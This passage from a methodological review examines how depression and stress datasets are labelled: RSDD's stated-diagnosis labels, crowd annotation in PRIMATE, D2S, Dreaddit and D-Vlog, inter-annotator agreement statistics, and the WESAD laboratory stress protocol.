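The speech model flagged 19 of the 20 patients but also 13 of the 19 controls. A model given three facts about a person's background did at least as well. The speech figure may be slightly too high, since the team tried five kinds of model and reported the best for each input. With only 39 people, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 0.52 to 0.75 for speech and from 0.67 to 0.94 for the questionnaire. Adding speech to the questionnaire hardly changed the AUC, though it found three more patients and wrongly flagged three more controls.

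For some voice measures, the difference between patients and controls reversed between the two hospitals. Shimmer, the small variation in loudness from one vibration of the vocal folds to the next, was higher in patients than in controls in Aachen but lower in Oldenburg when they told the negative story. Menne and colleagues attribute this to recording conditions, and the two sites used different tablets. Total speaking time and pauses were more robust measures in the pooled data, where patients spoke and paused for longer than controls. The participants also differed in age, averaging about 26 in Aachen, while in Oldenburg the patients averaged 38 and the controls 42.

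The patients in Oldenburg also reported milder symptoms, with an average BDI-II score of 16 compared with 26 in Aachen, so part of the fall from 0.93 is probably a spectrum effect. The Oldenburg scores varied so widely (a standard deviation of 15) that some patients must have reported hardly any symptoms, which would explain why the questionnaire missed 9 of the 20. All of them were in treatment, and some may have largely recovered. For those patients, a low score accurately described the past two weeks and counted as an error only because they still had the diagnosis.

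## Social media users who say they have been diagnosed

Clinical speech corpora rarely include more than a hundred patients, because a clinician has to see each one. Researchers who study social media can collect thousands of cases without meeting anyone, by searching public posts for users who say they have been diagnosed. They then train a model on those users' other posts. *Quantifying Mental Health Signals in Twitter* (Coppersmith, Dredze and Harman, 2014), an early example, applied simple language-processing methods to public tweets. Later teams used the approach on other platforms.

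### From a sentence to a label

The Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) is one of the largest of its kind. To build it, Yates, Cohan and Goharian (2017), in *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums*, searched Reddit posts from January 2006 to October 2016 for statements of a diagnosis. According to the Georgetown IR Lab, which distributes the dataset, one of five strings, such as "major depressive" or the misspelling "depresion", had to appear within 80 characters of a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with". The search excluded posts that matched a pattern such as "mother was diagnosed with", and users with fewer than 100 posts before the one stating a diagnosis.

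Three annotators without clinical training then read each matching post and decided whether the writer was really claiming a diagnosis. Yates and colleagues kept the users whom at least two annotators accepted. The most common false matches were hypotheticals ("if I was diagnosed with depression"), negations and quotations of other people.

A model could have identified these users just by looking for the word "depression". To prevent this, the team removed any of their posts that contained a term related to depression or appeared in a mental health forum, including the posts in which they reported their diagnosis. Users with any such posts could not be controls.

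The team also wanted to stop models from relying on people's hobbies, so they matched each diagnosed user with 12 controls who posted in similar forums and about as often. They measured similarity by the Hellinger distance. If *p* and *q* are the shares of two users' posts that go to each forum, then:

distance = √(1 − Σ√(*pq*))

If a user writes half their posts in a gaming forum and half in a cooking forum, their distance to a control user is 0 if the control does the same, 0.23 if the control splits their posts 80 to 20, and 0.54 if the control posts only in the gaming forum.

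The finished RSDD dataset has 9,210 diagnosed users and 107,274 controls, so 7.9% of its users are labelled as depressed. *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (Macky Aleagha, Zohari and Haghir Chehreghani, 2025) gives 9,921 and 107,316 instead, which match neither the original paper nor the dataset's own page. The 2025 paper's two sample posts also cannot come from RSDD. One announces a diagnosis, and the team that built RSDD would have deleted it. The other mentions playing a video game that came out in 2020, after the dataset was built.

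The best model in the original paper, a neural network that read up to 1,500 posts per person, had an F1 of 0.65 for the diagnosed class. It found 57% of the diagnosed users, and 75% of the people it flagged had the label.

### How common such labels are

In *Methodologies for Monitoring Mental Health on Twitter*, Di Cara, Maggio and colleagues (2023) reviewed 164 studies that predicted depression, suicidality and other outcomes. The studies used 119 datasets, and the reviewers were able to find some details of how most of these were labelled.

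| Basis of the label | Datasets | Who checked the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords, such as using "depress" more than five times in two weeks | 51 | Experts 20, non-experts 18, nobody 13 |
| Stated diagnosis | 29 | Experts 2, non-experts 14, nobody 13 |
| Questionnaire or other report from the user | 12 | – |
| News or family report of a suicide | 4 | – |
| Following or retweeting certain accounts | 2 | – |
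| Score from sentiment-analysis software | 2 | – |
| Random tweets, then screened | 5 | – |
| Unknown | 14 | – |

Only the 16 datasets that used reports from users, families or the news had labels from outside the collected tweets. For the 80 datasets built on keywords or stated diagnoses, it was often unclear whether the researchers had removed the search terms before training. If they had not, a model could score well by detecting those terms.

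Tang, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a more recent estimate in *AI in the Wild*, a meta-analysis of 67 studies of depression on social media. They write that about 75% of datasets rely on weak supervision, meaning forum membership, self-disclosure keywords or crowd annotation. But they support this figure with two papers whose titles concern multimodal and facial diagnosis, not with their own data. In their own coding, 76.5% of labels came from human annotation and 5.9% from self-disclosure, or 82.4% together, while self-report scales supplied 10.3% and clinical assessments 7.4%. The 75% figure is therefore roughly right for social media but probably too low. Stated diagnoses account for only a small part of the weakly supervised labels, since most of the newer studies had people judge the posts.

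### False statements and doubtful diagnoses

Annotators miss some errors. For *RSDD-Time*, MacAvaney, Desmet and colleagues (2018) had at least two people reread each of 598 diagnosis posts sampled at random from RSDD. They found 25 false positives, such as diagnoses of other conditions, and 16 posts in which the diagnosis was in doubt, for example because a doctor had later changed it to ADHD. These 41 posts are 7% of the sample, which would correspond to about 630 of the 9,210 diagnosed users. The readers often disagreed about which posts were false positives (kappa = 0.43) and which were doubtful (kappa = 0.22), so the true share could be somewhat different.

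A joke or a lie that reads like a sincere statement would pass both checks. Yates and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify whether users are truthful. The problem is probably worse for conditions whose names people use loosely. In a study of schizophrenia described below, two psychiatrists read the statements of 635 Twitter users and the surrounding tweets. The researchers kept 153 users whose statements the psychiatrists considered genuine.

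### Diagnoses that are years old

A user who truthfully reports a diagnosis of depression may no longer be depressed. MacAvaney and colleagues recorded whether each post in their sample suggested that the depression was current.

| Condition at the time of the post | Posts |
|---|---|
| Current or probably current | 318 (53%) |
| Unclear | 225 (38%) |
| Past or probably past | 55 (9%) |

The annotators could date the diagnosis in 190 posts. It was more than three years old in 97 of these (51%) and from the previous two months in only 27 (14%). RSDD nevertheless applies the label to a person's whole posting history, including posts from before the diagnosis. Yates and colleagues' model performed better on later posts, with an F1 on the validation set of 0.64 when given each user's latest 1,500 posts and 0.57 when given the earliest 1,500.

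*Then and Now* (Harrigian and Dredze, 2022) tests how long a disclosure stays relevant. It uses a Twitter dataset from a 2015 research competition, with 477 people who had disclosed a depression diagnosis and 872 controls. Experts had checked the disclosures, and the controls were random users of similar estimated age and gender. Harrigian and Dredze obtained tweets up to 2021 for 444 of those who had disclosed a diagnosis but only 172 of the controls, and could not fully explain the difference.

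They divided the tweets into three periods, trained a simple classifier on each period and tested each classifier on all three. Every test used equal numbers of disclosers and controls, with 250 tweets per person after tweets about mental health were filtered out. The table gives the average AUC over 1,000 random splits of the users.

| Trained on | Tested on 2012–2015 | Tested on 2015–2018 | Tested on 2018–2021 |
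|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 2015–2018 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 2018–2021 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The classifiers did best in the period of the original disclosures, but only slightly. This could mean that most of the disclosers were still depressed years later, or that the classifiers were detecting something other than depression.

One of the researchers read up to 30 tweets per person from each period, choosing those that had most increased the classifier's estimate of depression. He looked mainly for the nine DSM-5 criteria.

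| Period | Disclosers with at least some evidence | Disclosers with strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2015 | 164 of 215 (76%) | 136 (63%) |
| 2015–2018 | 49 of 107 (46%) | 28 (26%) |
| 2018–2021 | 31 of 79 (39%) | 16 (20%) |

The decline probably overstates how many people recovered. Everyone in this group had entered the dataset by posting an explicit disclosure in the first period, and such disclosures automatically counted as strong evidence. People may also have stopped tweeting about their depression while still having it. Two other readers agreed only moderately with the original coding (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.44).

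Even so, the evidence of depression fell much more than the AUC did. Suppose the classifiers could distinguish disclosers from controls only when the disclosers still showed evidence of depression. The overall AUC would then be a weighted average of the AUC for those disclosers and 0.5 for the rest. An overall AUC of 0.71 with 76% showing such evidence implies an AUC of 0.78 for that group. With only 39% showing it, the overall AUC should have fallen to about 0.61, but it was 0.68. The classifiers must have been using some other, more lasting difference between disclosers and controls.

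### People who disclose a diagnosis

Users who disclose a diagnosis may be more willing than others to talk about private matters in public. Harrigian and Dredze noticed that they often tweeted about sex, family conflict and drug use. This makes sense, because researchers had selected them for posting a fact about their health that many people would keep private. A classifier trained to separate them from random users can do well by recognising these topics, and would still do well after the depression had passed.

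The disclosers also included many fans of Harry Styles and Demi Lovato, apparently because fans were discussing the mental health of young celebrities when the dataset's creators collected the tweets. Automated horoscope tweets were unusually common among the controls. Harrigian and Dredze filtered out such tweets for their AUC tests, but a team unaware of them could have mistaken an interest in pop music for a sign of depression.

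Matching controls to diagnosed users can remove some of these differences. RSDD's controls post in the same forums as the diagnosed users, which should make it harder for a classifier to tell the groups apart by their interests. But the controls may still be less open about themselves. To separate signs of depression from signs of openness, researchers would need data from people who have depression but do not mention it online, and a search for disclosures cannot find them.

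### Depressed people among the controls

Harrigian and Dredze found strong evidence of depression in 3 of 83 controls (4%) from the original period, and at least some evidence in 15 (18%). Because the sample is so small, the true share with strong evidence could plausibly be from about 1% to 10%. These controls were random Twitter users, so one would expect some of them to have depression.

RSDD excludes users who mention depression from its control group, but this does not remove people who have depression and never mention it. The rule also makes the control group unusual, since many people without depression use the word at some point. Diagnosed users may therefore be easier for a model to distinguish from these controls than from Reddit users in general.

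Even a small share of depressed users among the controls matters because there are so many controls. RSDD's test set has 3,070 diagnosed users and 35,775 controls. Judging by the published scores, the best model flagged about 1,750 of the diagnosed users and 580 of the controls. If only 2% of the controls were depressed, that would be about 715 people, more than the 580 flagged. Some of those 580 may therefore be correct detections, but the labels cannot show how many. A model trained on these labels also learns to classify depressed people as healthy if they don't mention their depression.

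### Testing the models on patients

The most direct test of a stated-diagnosis model is to apply it to people whom clinicians have assessed. Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues did this for schizophrenia in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (2019). They trained three models on Twitter users, each with a different proxy label. One used people who followed a schizophrenia organisation, another used people who stated a diagnosis, and the third used only those whose statements psychiatrists had judged genuine. For comparison, they trained a fourth model on clinically diagnosed patients and healthy controls who had shared their Facebook or Twitter archives. They then tested all four on 20 other patients and 9 other controls from the same clinical study.

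| Label used for training | AUC on the same kind of data | AUC on clinical test group | Patients flagged (of 20) | Controls flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows an organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Stated diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
| Stated diagnosis, checked by psychiatrists | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The stated-diagnosis model's AUC fell by 0.42, to below chance. With only 29 people, a standard formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.61, so the model may have done no worse than chance, but it clearly did not keep its original accuracy. Of the three proxy labels, following an organisation produced the best score on its own data but the worst on patients, perhaps because carers, clinicians and charities also follow such accounts.

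The model trained on followers misclassified a healthy person who had joked about being mentally ill as a patient. The model trained on checked statements misclassified a patient as healthy because they wrote mostly about travel and hobbies. It had learned to recognise people who write about their illness, but many patients do not write about theirs.

The platform, as well as the labels, changed between training and testing. The proxy models learned from tweets, whereas 99% of the posts in the clinical data came from Facebook. Ernala and colleagues compared the vocabulary of the two platforms and judged it similar enough to combine them, but a classifier may not transfer even when average vocabulary is similar. The clinically trained model also had an advantage, because 83% of the patients had supplied Facebook data, compared with 58% of the controls. A model that only recognised the platform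 would have an AUC of about 0.62. The drop from 0.80 to 0.38 therefore combines the effects of the label, the platform and the way the researchers recruited people. It was also measured for schizophrenia, and the drop for a depression model might be larger or smaller.

### Better labels and their cost

Harrigian and Dredze recommend recording when each diagnosis took place and which other conditions the person mentions, matching controls more closely, and removing accidental differences such as the fan accounts. Recording dates would be the simplest improvement, but keeping only users with recent diagnoses would shrink the datasets. Only 64 of the 598 posts in MacAvaney and colleagues' sample clearly referred to a diagnosis from the past year. At that rate, RSDD would keep about 990 of its 9,210 diagnosed users, which is still over ten times the number of patients in C-MIND, the Chinese speech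 corpus with the most careful diagnoses. The diagnoses would mostly have to be dated by hand, since MacAvaney and colleagues' best automatic classifier had a macro-F1 of only 0.46 for how recent a diagnosis was.

In 2026, Tang and colleagues published a framework for checking models against evidence other than the posts. Its measures include the error in predicted PHQ-9 scores, the stability of predictions over several weeks and clinicians' judgement of the model's explanations. These checks require researchers to contact at least some users, and models may do worse on them. Tang and colleagues report that models with scale-based or clinical labels did significantly worse than those with crowd labels, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for language models in a smaller meta-analysis. But the *t* value Tang and colleagues give for this comparison, −0.12, is far too small to be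 significant, so one of the reported figures must be wrong.

### The case for stated diagnoses

MacAvaney and colleagues note that automated searches for stated diagnoses have found tens of thousands of users with depression, whereas surveys have found hundreds. A large dataset lets researchers study uncommon patterns of language and test models on thousands of people, instead of the 35 in the DAIC-WOZ evaluation set or the 56 in the E-DAIC one. A stated diagnosis is also more specific than a keyword, because "I was diagnosed with depression" is much better evidence of depression than "I'm so depressed today". Harrigian and Dredze consider it a strength of the method that most users who disclosed a diagnosis showed clear signs of depression around the time they disclosed it.

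The people labelled by this method don't have to fill in forms or attend interviews, which matters when they are unwell. But they have not agreed to take part, and removing their names gives limited protection. Yates and colleagues found that a search engine could identify the author of a post even from a paraphrase, so they published only short phrases. Researchers who want RSDD must sign an agreement not to contact or identify anyone in it.

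Some of the method's developers wanted to track population trends rather than judge individuals. In Healio's *Twitter used to track mental health trends* (2014), Dredze suggested that the results could help officials decide where counselling is most needed, for example after a shooting or a tornado. A model can be wrong about many individuals and still track a trend if its error rates stay constant. For example, the RSDD model flagged 57% of depressed users and 1.6% of others, as measured against RSDD's own labels. At those rates, if depression rose from 8% to 10% of users, the share flagged would rise from 6.0% to 7.1%. That increase is smaller than the true one, but an analyst could correct for the difference.

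However, error rates may not stay constant. If a celebrity's illness became a popular topic and the model's false-alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 2.8%, the share flagged would also reach 7.1%, even though nobody's health had changed. Harrigian and Dredze cite studies in which estimates from social media disagreed with one another and with traditional surveys.

Researchers can at least compare population estimates with official figures. In *Data Infrastructures in Context*, De Choudhury describes a project that forecast weekly suicide deaths in the United States and checked the forecasts against death records. It used the volume of posts and searches on relevant topics, so it needed no labels for individuals. A forecast that combined past seasonal patterns with data from crisis lines, poison centres and emergency departments had a typical weekly error of 42.3 deaths. Adding the social media and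 search data reduced the error only to 41.8.

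## Posts and videos judged by human annotators

Some researchers ask annotators to read posts or watch videos and judge whether they show signs of depression or stress. This lets them include people who describe their symptoms without naming a diagnosis, whom a search for stated diagnoses would miss. Annotators don't need to contact the author, but they know only what the author chose to post.

### PRIMATE: which PHQ-9 questions a post answers

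Gupta, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Automate Follow-up Question Generation using Process Knowledge for Depression Triage*, built the PRIMATE dataset to help chatbots choose follow-up questions about depression without repeating any the person has already answered. Five crowd workers went through the nine PHQ-9 questions for each of 2,003 posts from r/depression_help, a support forum on Reddit. The label for each question was "yes" if the post already contained the answer and "no" otherwise.

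The workers' agreement was 0.67 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Agreement rose to 0.85 after mental health professionals reviewed the annotations and suggested improvements.

Strictly, "yes" in PRIMATE means that the post answers the question about a symptom, whether or not the writer has that symptom. For example, a post saying that the writer sleeps well answers the question about sleep. Researchers who train models on PRIMATE, however, treat "yes" as a sign that the symptom is present.

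The sample annotation that Gupta and colleagues published contains a doubtful reading. A student asking whether to use a university's free psychological service mentions crying for no reason and everything feeling heavy. The annotation treats these symptoms as an answer to the question about having little interest or pleasure in doing things. They suggest low mood, but they do not show whether the student still enjoys anything. The annotation also counts being unable to afford therapy as evidence of feeling like a failure.

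### A second reading of 170 posts

In *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (2024), Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias trained six language models on PRIMATE. Some of the larger models were better than the smallest, DistilBERT, at detecting suicidal thoughts, but every larger model was worse than DistilBERT at detecting loss of interest. The team suspected that faulty labels were the cause. Loss of interest is one of the two core symptoms of depression, so errors in this label matter more than most.

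Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, read 170 posts for loss of interest. These were the posts, from a random validation set of 200, in which DistilBERT had got at least one symptom wrong. Sirts labelled a post "mentioned" if it referred to the symptom without showing how long or how intense it was, and "answerable" if it gave clear evidence. Sirts also highlighted the words that supported each positive label and noted whether the writer was describing their own symptoms.

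The paper reports that false positives were the most common error but does not give their number. The counts below follow from its accuracy, precision and recall figures, and give the same kappa values as the paper.

| PRIMATE label for loss of interest | Posts | Mentioned, according to Sirts | Answerable, according to Sirts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 81 | 22 (27%) | 7 (9%) |
| No | 89 | 16 (18%) | 5 (6%) |

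By this count, 59 of the 81 posts marked "yes" were false positives, or 74 by the stricter "answerable" standard. (If "mentioned" excludes the "answerable" posts, 52 of the 81 fit neither category.) The original labels poorly predicted whether Sirts would find a mention, which occurred in 27% of the posts marked "yes" and 18% of those marked "no". Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.09 for "mentioned" and 0.03 for "answerable".

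Milintsevich and colleagues paraphrase a post whose writer has tried to talk to a man about ways of dealing with stress, but "he's not really interested". Someone matching phrases to the PHQ-9 could mistake this for loss of interest, although it describes another person's reaction to a conversation. The researchers do not report how PRIMATE labelled this post. In 18 of the 170 posts, the writer was describing someone else's symptom. Many of the false positives were closer to "inner tension", an item on a different depression scale.

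The selection of posts cannot explain the result, because the 170 posts were 85% of a random sample. Even if the other 30 posts had all been correctly labeled "yes" in PRIMATE, 59 of 111 positive labels (53%) would still have been wrong. A stronger objection is that the new labels came from one person, so nobody knows how often a second professional would have agreed. The "answerable" standard also required evidence that the person had once enjoyed something, whereas the PHQ-9 asks only about little interest or pleasure. The finding covers only one symptom, which is unusually hard to define, and PRIMATE's labels for suicidal thoughts may be much better.

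On these posts, DistilBERT had an F1 of 0.58 against PRIMATE's original labels, 0.42 against Sirts's "mentioned" labels and 0.18 against her "answerable" labels. Surprisingly, PRIMATE's labels scored slightly lower than DistilBERT against Sirts's two sets, at 0.37 and 0.15. Some of the crowd workers' errors were probably random, and a model trained on many posts can partly average out random errors.

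### D2S: majority votes and a psychiatrist

*Identifying Depressive Symptoms from Tweets* (Yadav, Chauhan and colleagues, 2020) describes D2S, a dataset of 12,155 tweets, of which 3,738 are labelled with one or more of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. Four native English speakers from different disciplines read the tweets independently, using definitions and examples of each symptom. Their agreement (average kappa) was 0.83 for the symptoms and 0.87 for whether a tweet was depressive at all.

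The team settled disagreements by majority vote, and a psychiatrist decided the ties. A psychiatrist then checked 100 random tweets from each symptom category and from the non-depressive tweets, or about 1,000 in all. (Milintsevich and colleagues give the total as 100.) This check could catch a misunderstanding shared by all four annotators, which a majority vote cannot. But the description of the check omits the number of labels the psychiatrist overruled, so it gives no error rate.

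Short tweets also limit what any reader can tell about the writer. In one of the paper's examples of a sleep problem, reworded for privacy, the writer says only that the night is rough and not good at all. They may have been lying awake or had an argument at a party.

### Dreaddit: does the writer sound stressed?

Turcan and McKeown (2019) collected 187,444 posts for *Dreaddit*, a stress dataset, from ten Reddit communities about abuse, relationships, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and money problems. They divided the posts into five-sentence segments and sent 4,000 of these to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. At least five workers who had passed a qualification test labelled each segment "stress", "not stress" or "can't tell". Workers earned 12 cents for each batch of five segments, but only if they correctly answered a check question hidden in the batch.

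The instructions defined stress as strain caused by demanding circumstances, which workers were to count only if the writer also felt negatively about it. In one example, someone finds a job interview intimidating but is excited about the job, which counts as "not stress". Workers had to judge the feelings the writer expressed and ignore whether they themselves found the situation stressful.

Turcan and McKeown discarded annotations that failed checks and segments that at least half the workers could not judge. This left 3,553 segments, 52.3% of them labelled stressed by majority vote. Fleiss' kappa was 0.47. The workers were unanimous on 39% of the segments. On another 32%, the majority was three in five or less, so one different answer could have changed the label. In one of these, the writer is facing eviction and cannot pay the bill for a sick dog, and three of five workers chose "stress".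 The other two may have been following the instructions carefully, since the writer mostly asks for donations and says little about feelings.

A Dreaddit label means that most of a small group of readers thought the passage expressed unpleasant stress. It doesn't measure the writer's bodily response or how they felt for the rest of the day. Agreement can be much lower on other material. In *Detection and Analysis of Stress-Related Posts in Reddit Acamedic Communities* (2023), annotators who rated 100 posts from academic forums had a Fleiss' kappa of only about 0.13. The paper's stress classifier was 72% accurate on these posts, but that figure is hard to interpret because the annotators agreed so little.

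Workers labelled passages from only 2,929 posts in Dreaddit. *A Survey on Mental Health Datasets and Resources*, by Gong, Dai and colleagues, overstates the number by describing the dataset as more than 190,000 annotated posts and comments.

### D-Vlog: labels from words, predictions from faces and voices

For *D-vlog*, Yoon, Kang and colleagues (2022) labelled video blogs, in which one person talks to the camera. They downloaded 2,000 YouTube videos using searches such as "my depression diary" and another 2,000 using searches such as "daily vlog" and "haul vlog" (a video about recent purchases). Four college students each judged 1,000 videos. No two students watched the same video, so the team could not calculate agreement between them.

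The students watched each video with an automatic transcript. They labelled it as depression if the speaker described current symptoms, for example by mentioning suicidal thoughts or a change of medication. They did not apply the label if the speaker was only having a bad day or said they had recovered. The final dataset has 555 depression videos and 406 others, from 816 speakers.

Later papers describe these labels in different ways. *Uncovering Latent Depression Severity for Binary Depression Detection via Advantage-weighting Ranking* (2026) says they are based on self-reported symptoms in the videos, which a reader could mistake for questionnaire scores. The survey *Automatic Depression Assessment using Machine Learning* (2025) notes that non-experts assigned them and questions their reliability.

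D-Vlog's labels depend mainly on what speakers say, but Yoon and colleagues released only voice measurements and facial landmark positions. A model trained on D-Vlog therefore has to predict from someone's face and voice whether they are talking about being depressed. Yoon and colleagues' best model correctly classified 139 of 212 test videos (66%). Labeling every video depressed would have been correct about 58% of the time if the test set had the same proportion of depressed videos as the full dataset.

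Some of that modest advantage could come from the type of video. People film confessions and shopping videos with different lighting, camera angles and energy. *EDA* (2026) reports a lowered head posture in 93% of the depression videos in D-Vlog and 82% of the others. In LMVD, a similar dataset that volunteers labelled and clinicians checked, the shares were 21.8% and 22.0%. A sign of depression should appear in both datasets, so the difference in D-Vlog may reflect how people filmed themselves.

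Yoon and colleagues also tested their model on 38 people from DAIC-WOZ. It did better when trained on D-Vlog than when trained on DAIC-WOZ, which they took as evidence that D-Vlog's features are more useful. But the reported recall figures correspond to 21 correct answers with D-Vlog training and 20 with DAIC-WOZ training. If the 38 people had the usual share of positive screens, labeling everyone "not depressed" would have been right for about 27 of them.

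### Why agreement is not validity

Annotators can agree because they share a stereotype. If they all believe that depressed people look down and speak slowly, they will label shy or tired speakers as depressed, and kappa will be high even though the labels are wrong.

Even annotators without stereotypes see only what a person expresses. If the night-shift worker posted about her nights, every annotator could correctly mark a sleep problem, but she still would not be depressed. Annotators who rate stress in videos of speeches also see only what the speaker expresses.

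Agreement also rises when annotators discuss their answers, so the timing of the measurement matters. When Zheng and colleagues had clinically trained annotators summarise symptoms in DAIC-WOZ interviews, kappa was 0.71 on the first pass. Nine of 47 dialogues then went through a structured process for resolving disagreements. The kappas for the four parts of the summary range from 0.79 to 0.93, which suggests that they were calculated on the corrected versions. Only the first-pass figure measures how far independent readers agree. Agreement in PRIMATE likewise rose from 0.67 to 0.85, perhaps because the workers learned to apply the same rules, whether or not those rules were right.

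Agreement between annotators is also harder to interpret when a symptom is rare. Suppose two annotators read 1,000 posts and disagree about 40, so their raw agreement is 96%. The table shows how kappa changes with the number of posts each annotator marks as showing the symptom.

| Posts marked by each annotator | Marked by both | Raw agreement | Kappa | Marked by both, as a share of posts marked by either |
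|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (50%) | 480 | 96% | 0.92 | 92% |
| 100 (10%) | 80 | 96% | 0.78 | 67% |
| 50 (5%) | 30 | 96% | 0.58 | 43% |
| 30 (3%) | 10 | 96% | 0.31 | 20% |
| 20 (2%) | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0% |

In the last row, the annotators never mark the same post. They agree 96% of the time only because both leave 960 posts unmarked, and chance would produce the same figure. The low kappa correctly reflects this failure to agree on which posts to mark. But kappa also depends on how common a symptom is, so a lower value for a rare symptom does not necessarily mean that annotators read those posts less carefully.

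In D2S, only 122 of the 3,738 depressive tweets (3%) have the label for restless or slowed activity. The average kappa of 0.83 across symptoms does not show how well the annotators agreed on this label. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), which concerns clinical ratings of AI systems, recommends reporting reliability separately for each criterion. For symptom datasets, it would also be useful to report how many posts both annotators marked.

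### Majority votes and discarded disagreement

A majority vote removes random errors well, but it reinforces misunderstandings that annotators share. If each of five annotators labels 70% of posts correctly and their errors are independent, the majority labels about 84% correctly. But if each has a 70% chance of mistaking crying for loss of interest, the majority will mislabel about 84% of the posts that describe crying, and adding more annotators will raise that percentage.

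Annotators can also reach a majority while agreeing little overall. In *ReDepress* (2025), three clinical psychologists read Reddit posts for signs of relapse, including rumination (dwelling on negative thoughts) and biases in attention and memory. Fleiss' kappa for individual posts was between 0.17 and 0.39, while the paper's "majority agreement" figures were between 0.92 and 0.99. When three people answer a yes-or-no question, at least two always give the same answer, so a majority is not evidence of reliability. The psychologists agreed much more on whether a user had relapsed (0.76).

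Researchers can keep only the texts on which all annotators agree, but this discards much of the data. *The methodology of Constructing the Large-Scale Dataset* (2026), on suicidal signals in Russian posts, measured how often each rule for combining annotators' labels gave the label that the guidelines' author considered correct. Full agreement among three annotators was right every time but covered only 33% of the texts. An ordinary majority was right 91% of the time and covered 71%, and a looser majority rule was equally accurate and covered 93%.

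Removing disputed texts from test data makes a model look better. *Systematic Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reasoning and PHQ-9 Labeling for Depression Detection* (2025) started with 40,191 labelled tweets and used 3,132 of them, all with an annotator confidence above 0.95. This is a reasonable way to reduce label errors, but it creates a spectrum effect, in which results on clear cases may not hold for the other 92% of tweets, which a system monitoring Twitter would also have to handle.

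Removing some disputed texts from the training set can improve a model. Turcan and McKeown's best type of model had an F1 of 77.4 out of 100 when trained on every segment in Dreaddit's training set. Its F1 rose to 79.8 when they used only segments on which at least 80% of workers agreed, then fell to 78.5 with only unanimous segments, probably because there were fewer of them. The test segments that their models got wrong were often ones the workers had also disagreed on.

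Publishing every annotator's answer would let other teams choose among these methods or train a model to predict the share of readers who see stress in a passage. For the eviction post, 60% describes the workers' judgement more accurately than "stress".

### Experts who disagree

Replacing crowd workers with experts helps most when a label depends on a clinical distinction, such as that between sadness and loss of interest. Annotators within each group also vary. In the Russian study, three non-specialists matched the guideline author on 95%, 75% and 55% of examples, so testing annotators individually may matter as much as their qualifications. These match rates measure how well someone applies the guidelines and don't test whether the guidelines are valid.

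In two recent datasets, experts revised earlier labels. For *ReDSM5* (2025), a licensed psychologist reviewed 1,484 Reddit posts whose sentences three clinical experts had already labelled, and discarded some labels as "noisy". The psychologist also marked sentences that contradicted a symptom and wrote a reason for each decision. Readers can check those reasons, but the final labels depend on one person. For *CNSocialDepress* (2025), four senior researchers with expertise in psychology relabelled users from an existing Chinese dataset without relying on the original labels, and their labels differed from the originals for some users.

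Agreement among experts varies greatly with the task. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three raters used a four-level scale of suicide risk, and kappa for each pair was between 0.94 and 0.96. But this check covered only 20 of the 516 posts, and the version of kappa used penalises near misses lightly. Pairs of raters differed on two or three of the 20 posts. With three differences, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be from about 64% to 95%. The researchers left the disagreements unresolved and kept the original rater's labels.

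In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), two psychiatrists read clinical notes, and a third decided the disputed cases. When at least one of the two diagnosed moderate recurrent depression, both did in 92.4% of cases. The figure was 69.3% for paranoid schizophrenia and 62.8% for unspecified dementia. Agreement on depression was far better than in the DSM-5 field trials, but here both psychiatrists read the same notes.

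Some disagreements between annotators may have no correct resolution. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of experts who judged mental health AI, distinguishes measurement error from differences in clinical philosophy. Better instructions can reduce measurement error, but averaging scores cannot resolve differences in philosophy. If one clinician reads a bleak joke as a warning sign and another reads it as coping, a score halfway between them represents neither view. Annotators should have fewer such conflicts over whether a post mentions insomnia than over whether its author is at risk.

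### When a reader's judgement is the right label

Human annotation is the right source of labels when the target is what a text says. Forum moderators may want to find posts that mention suicidal thoughts so that they can reply, and a careful reader can judge whether a post mentions them. Human annotation also suits PRIMATE's original purpose, which depends on identifying what someone has already told a chatbot. A questionnaire score would be a worse label for these tasks, because a person with a high score can write a post about something else.

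The annotation scheme then has to separate the meanings that PRIMATE combined under "yes". *EDA* does this by recording which PHQ-9 symptom a video passage concerns, when the symptom occurred, and whether the speaker is reporting it, denying it, describing someone else or discussing it in general. It does not convert these records into questionnaire scores. A language model could do some of this annotation, but researchers would still need human annotations to check it against.

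To claim that a system detects depression or stress in the writer, a developer also needs evidence from the writer, such as a questionnaire or interview completed around the time of the post. The annotator agreement figures for PRIMATE, D2S and Dreaddit cannot replace that evidence.

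## WESAD: stress defined by a laboratory task

Few people could judge from a heart-rate trace whether the wearer felt stressed, so human annotation is uncommon for data from wearables. In *FEEL*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared 19 public datasets of pulse and skin-conductance recordings. Ten took their labels from self-report, eight from the task or stimulus the experimenter chose, and only one from expert annotators. WESAD (Wearable Stress and Affect Detection) is one of the eight labelled by task or stimulus.

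### The protocol

*Introducing WESAD, a Multimodal Dataset for Wearable Stress and Affect Detection* (Schmidt, Reiss and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of 17 graduate students at a Bosch research centre in Germany. The team discarded two recordings because of faulty sensors. The other 15 participants had an average age of 27.5, and 12 were men. The study excluded heavy smokers, pregnant women and people with a mental disorder, a chronic illness or heart disease.

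A chest device measured each participant's heartbeat, breathing, sweating, muscle activity, temperature and movement 700 times a second. A wristband measured pulse, sweating, temperature and movement at lower rates. Each session lasted about two hours.

| Condition | What participants did | Length | Class in the two-class task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Sat or stood at a table with magazines | 20 minutes | Non-stress |
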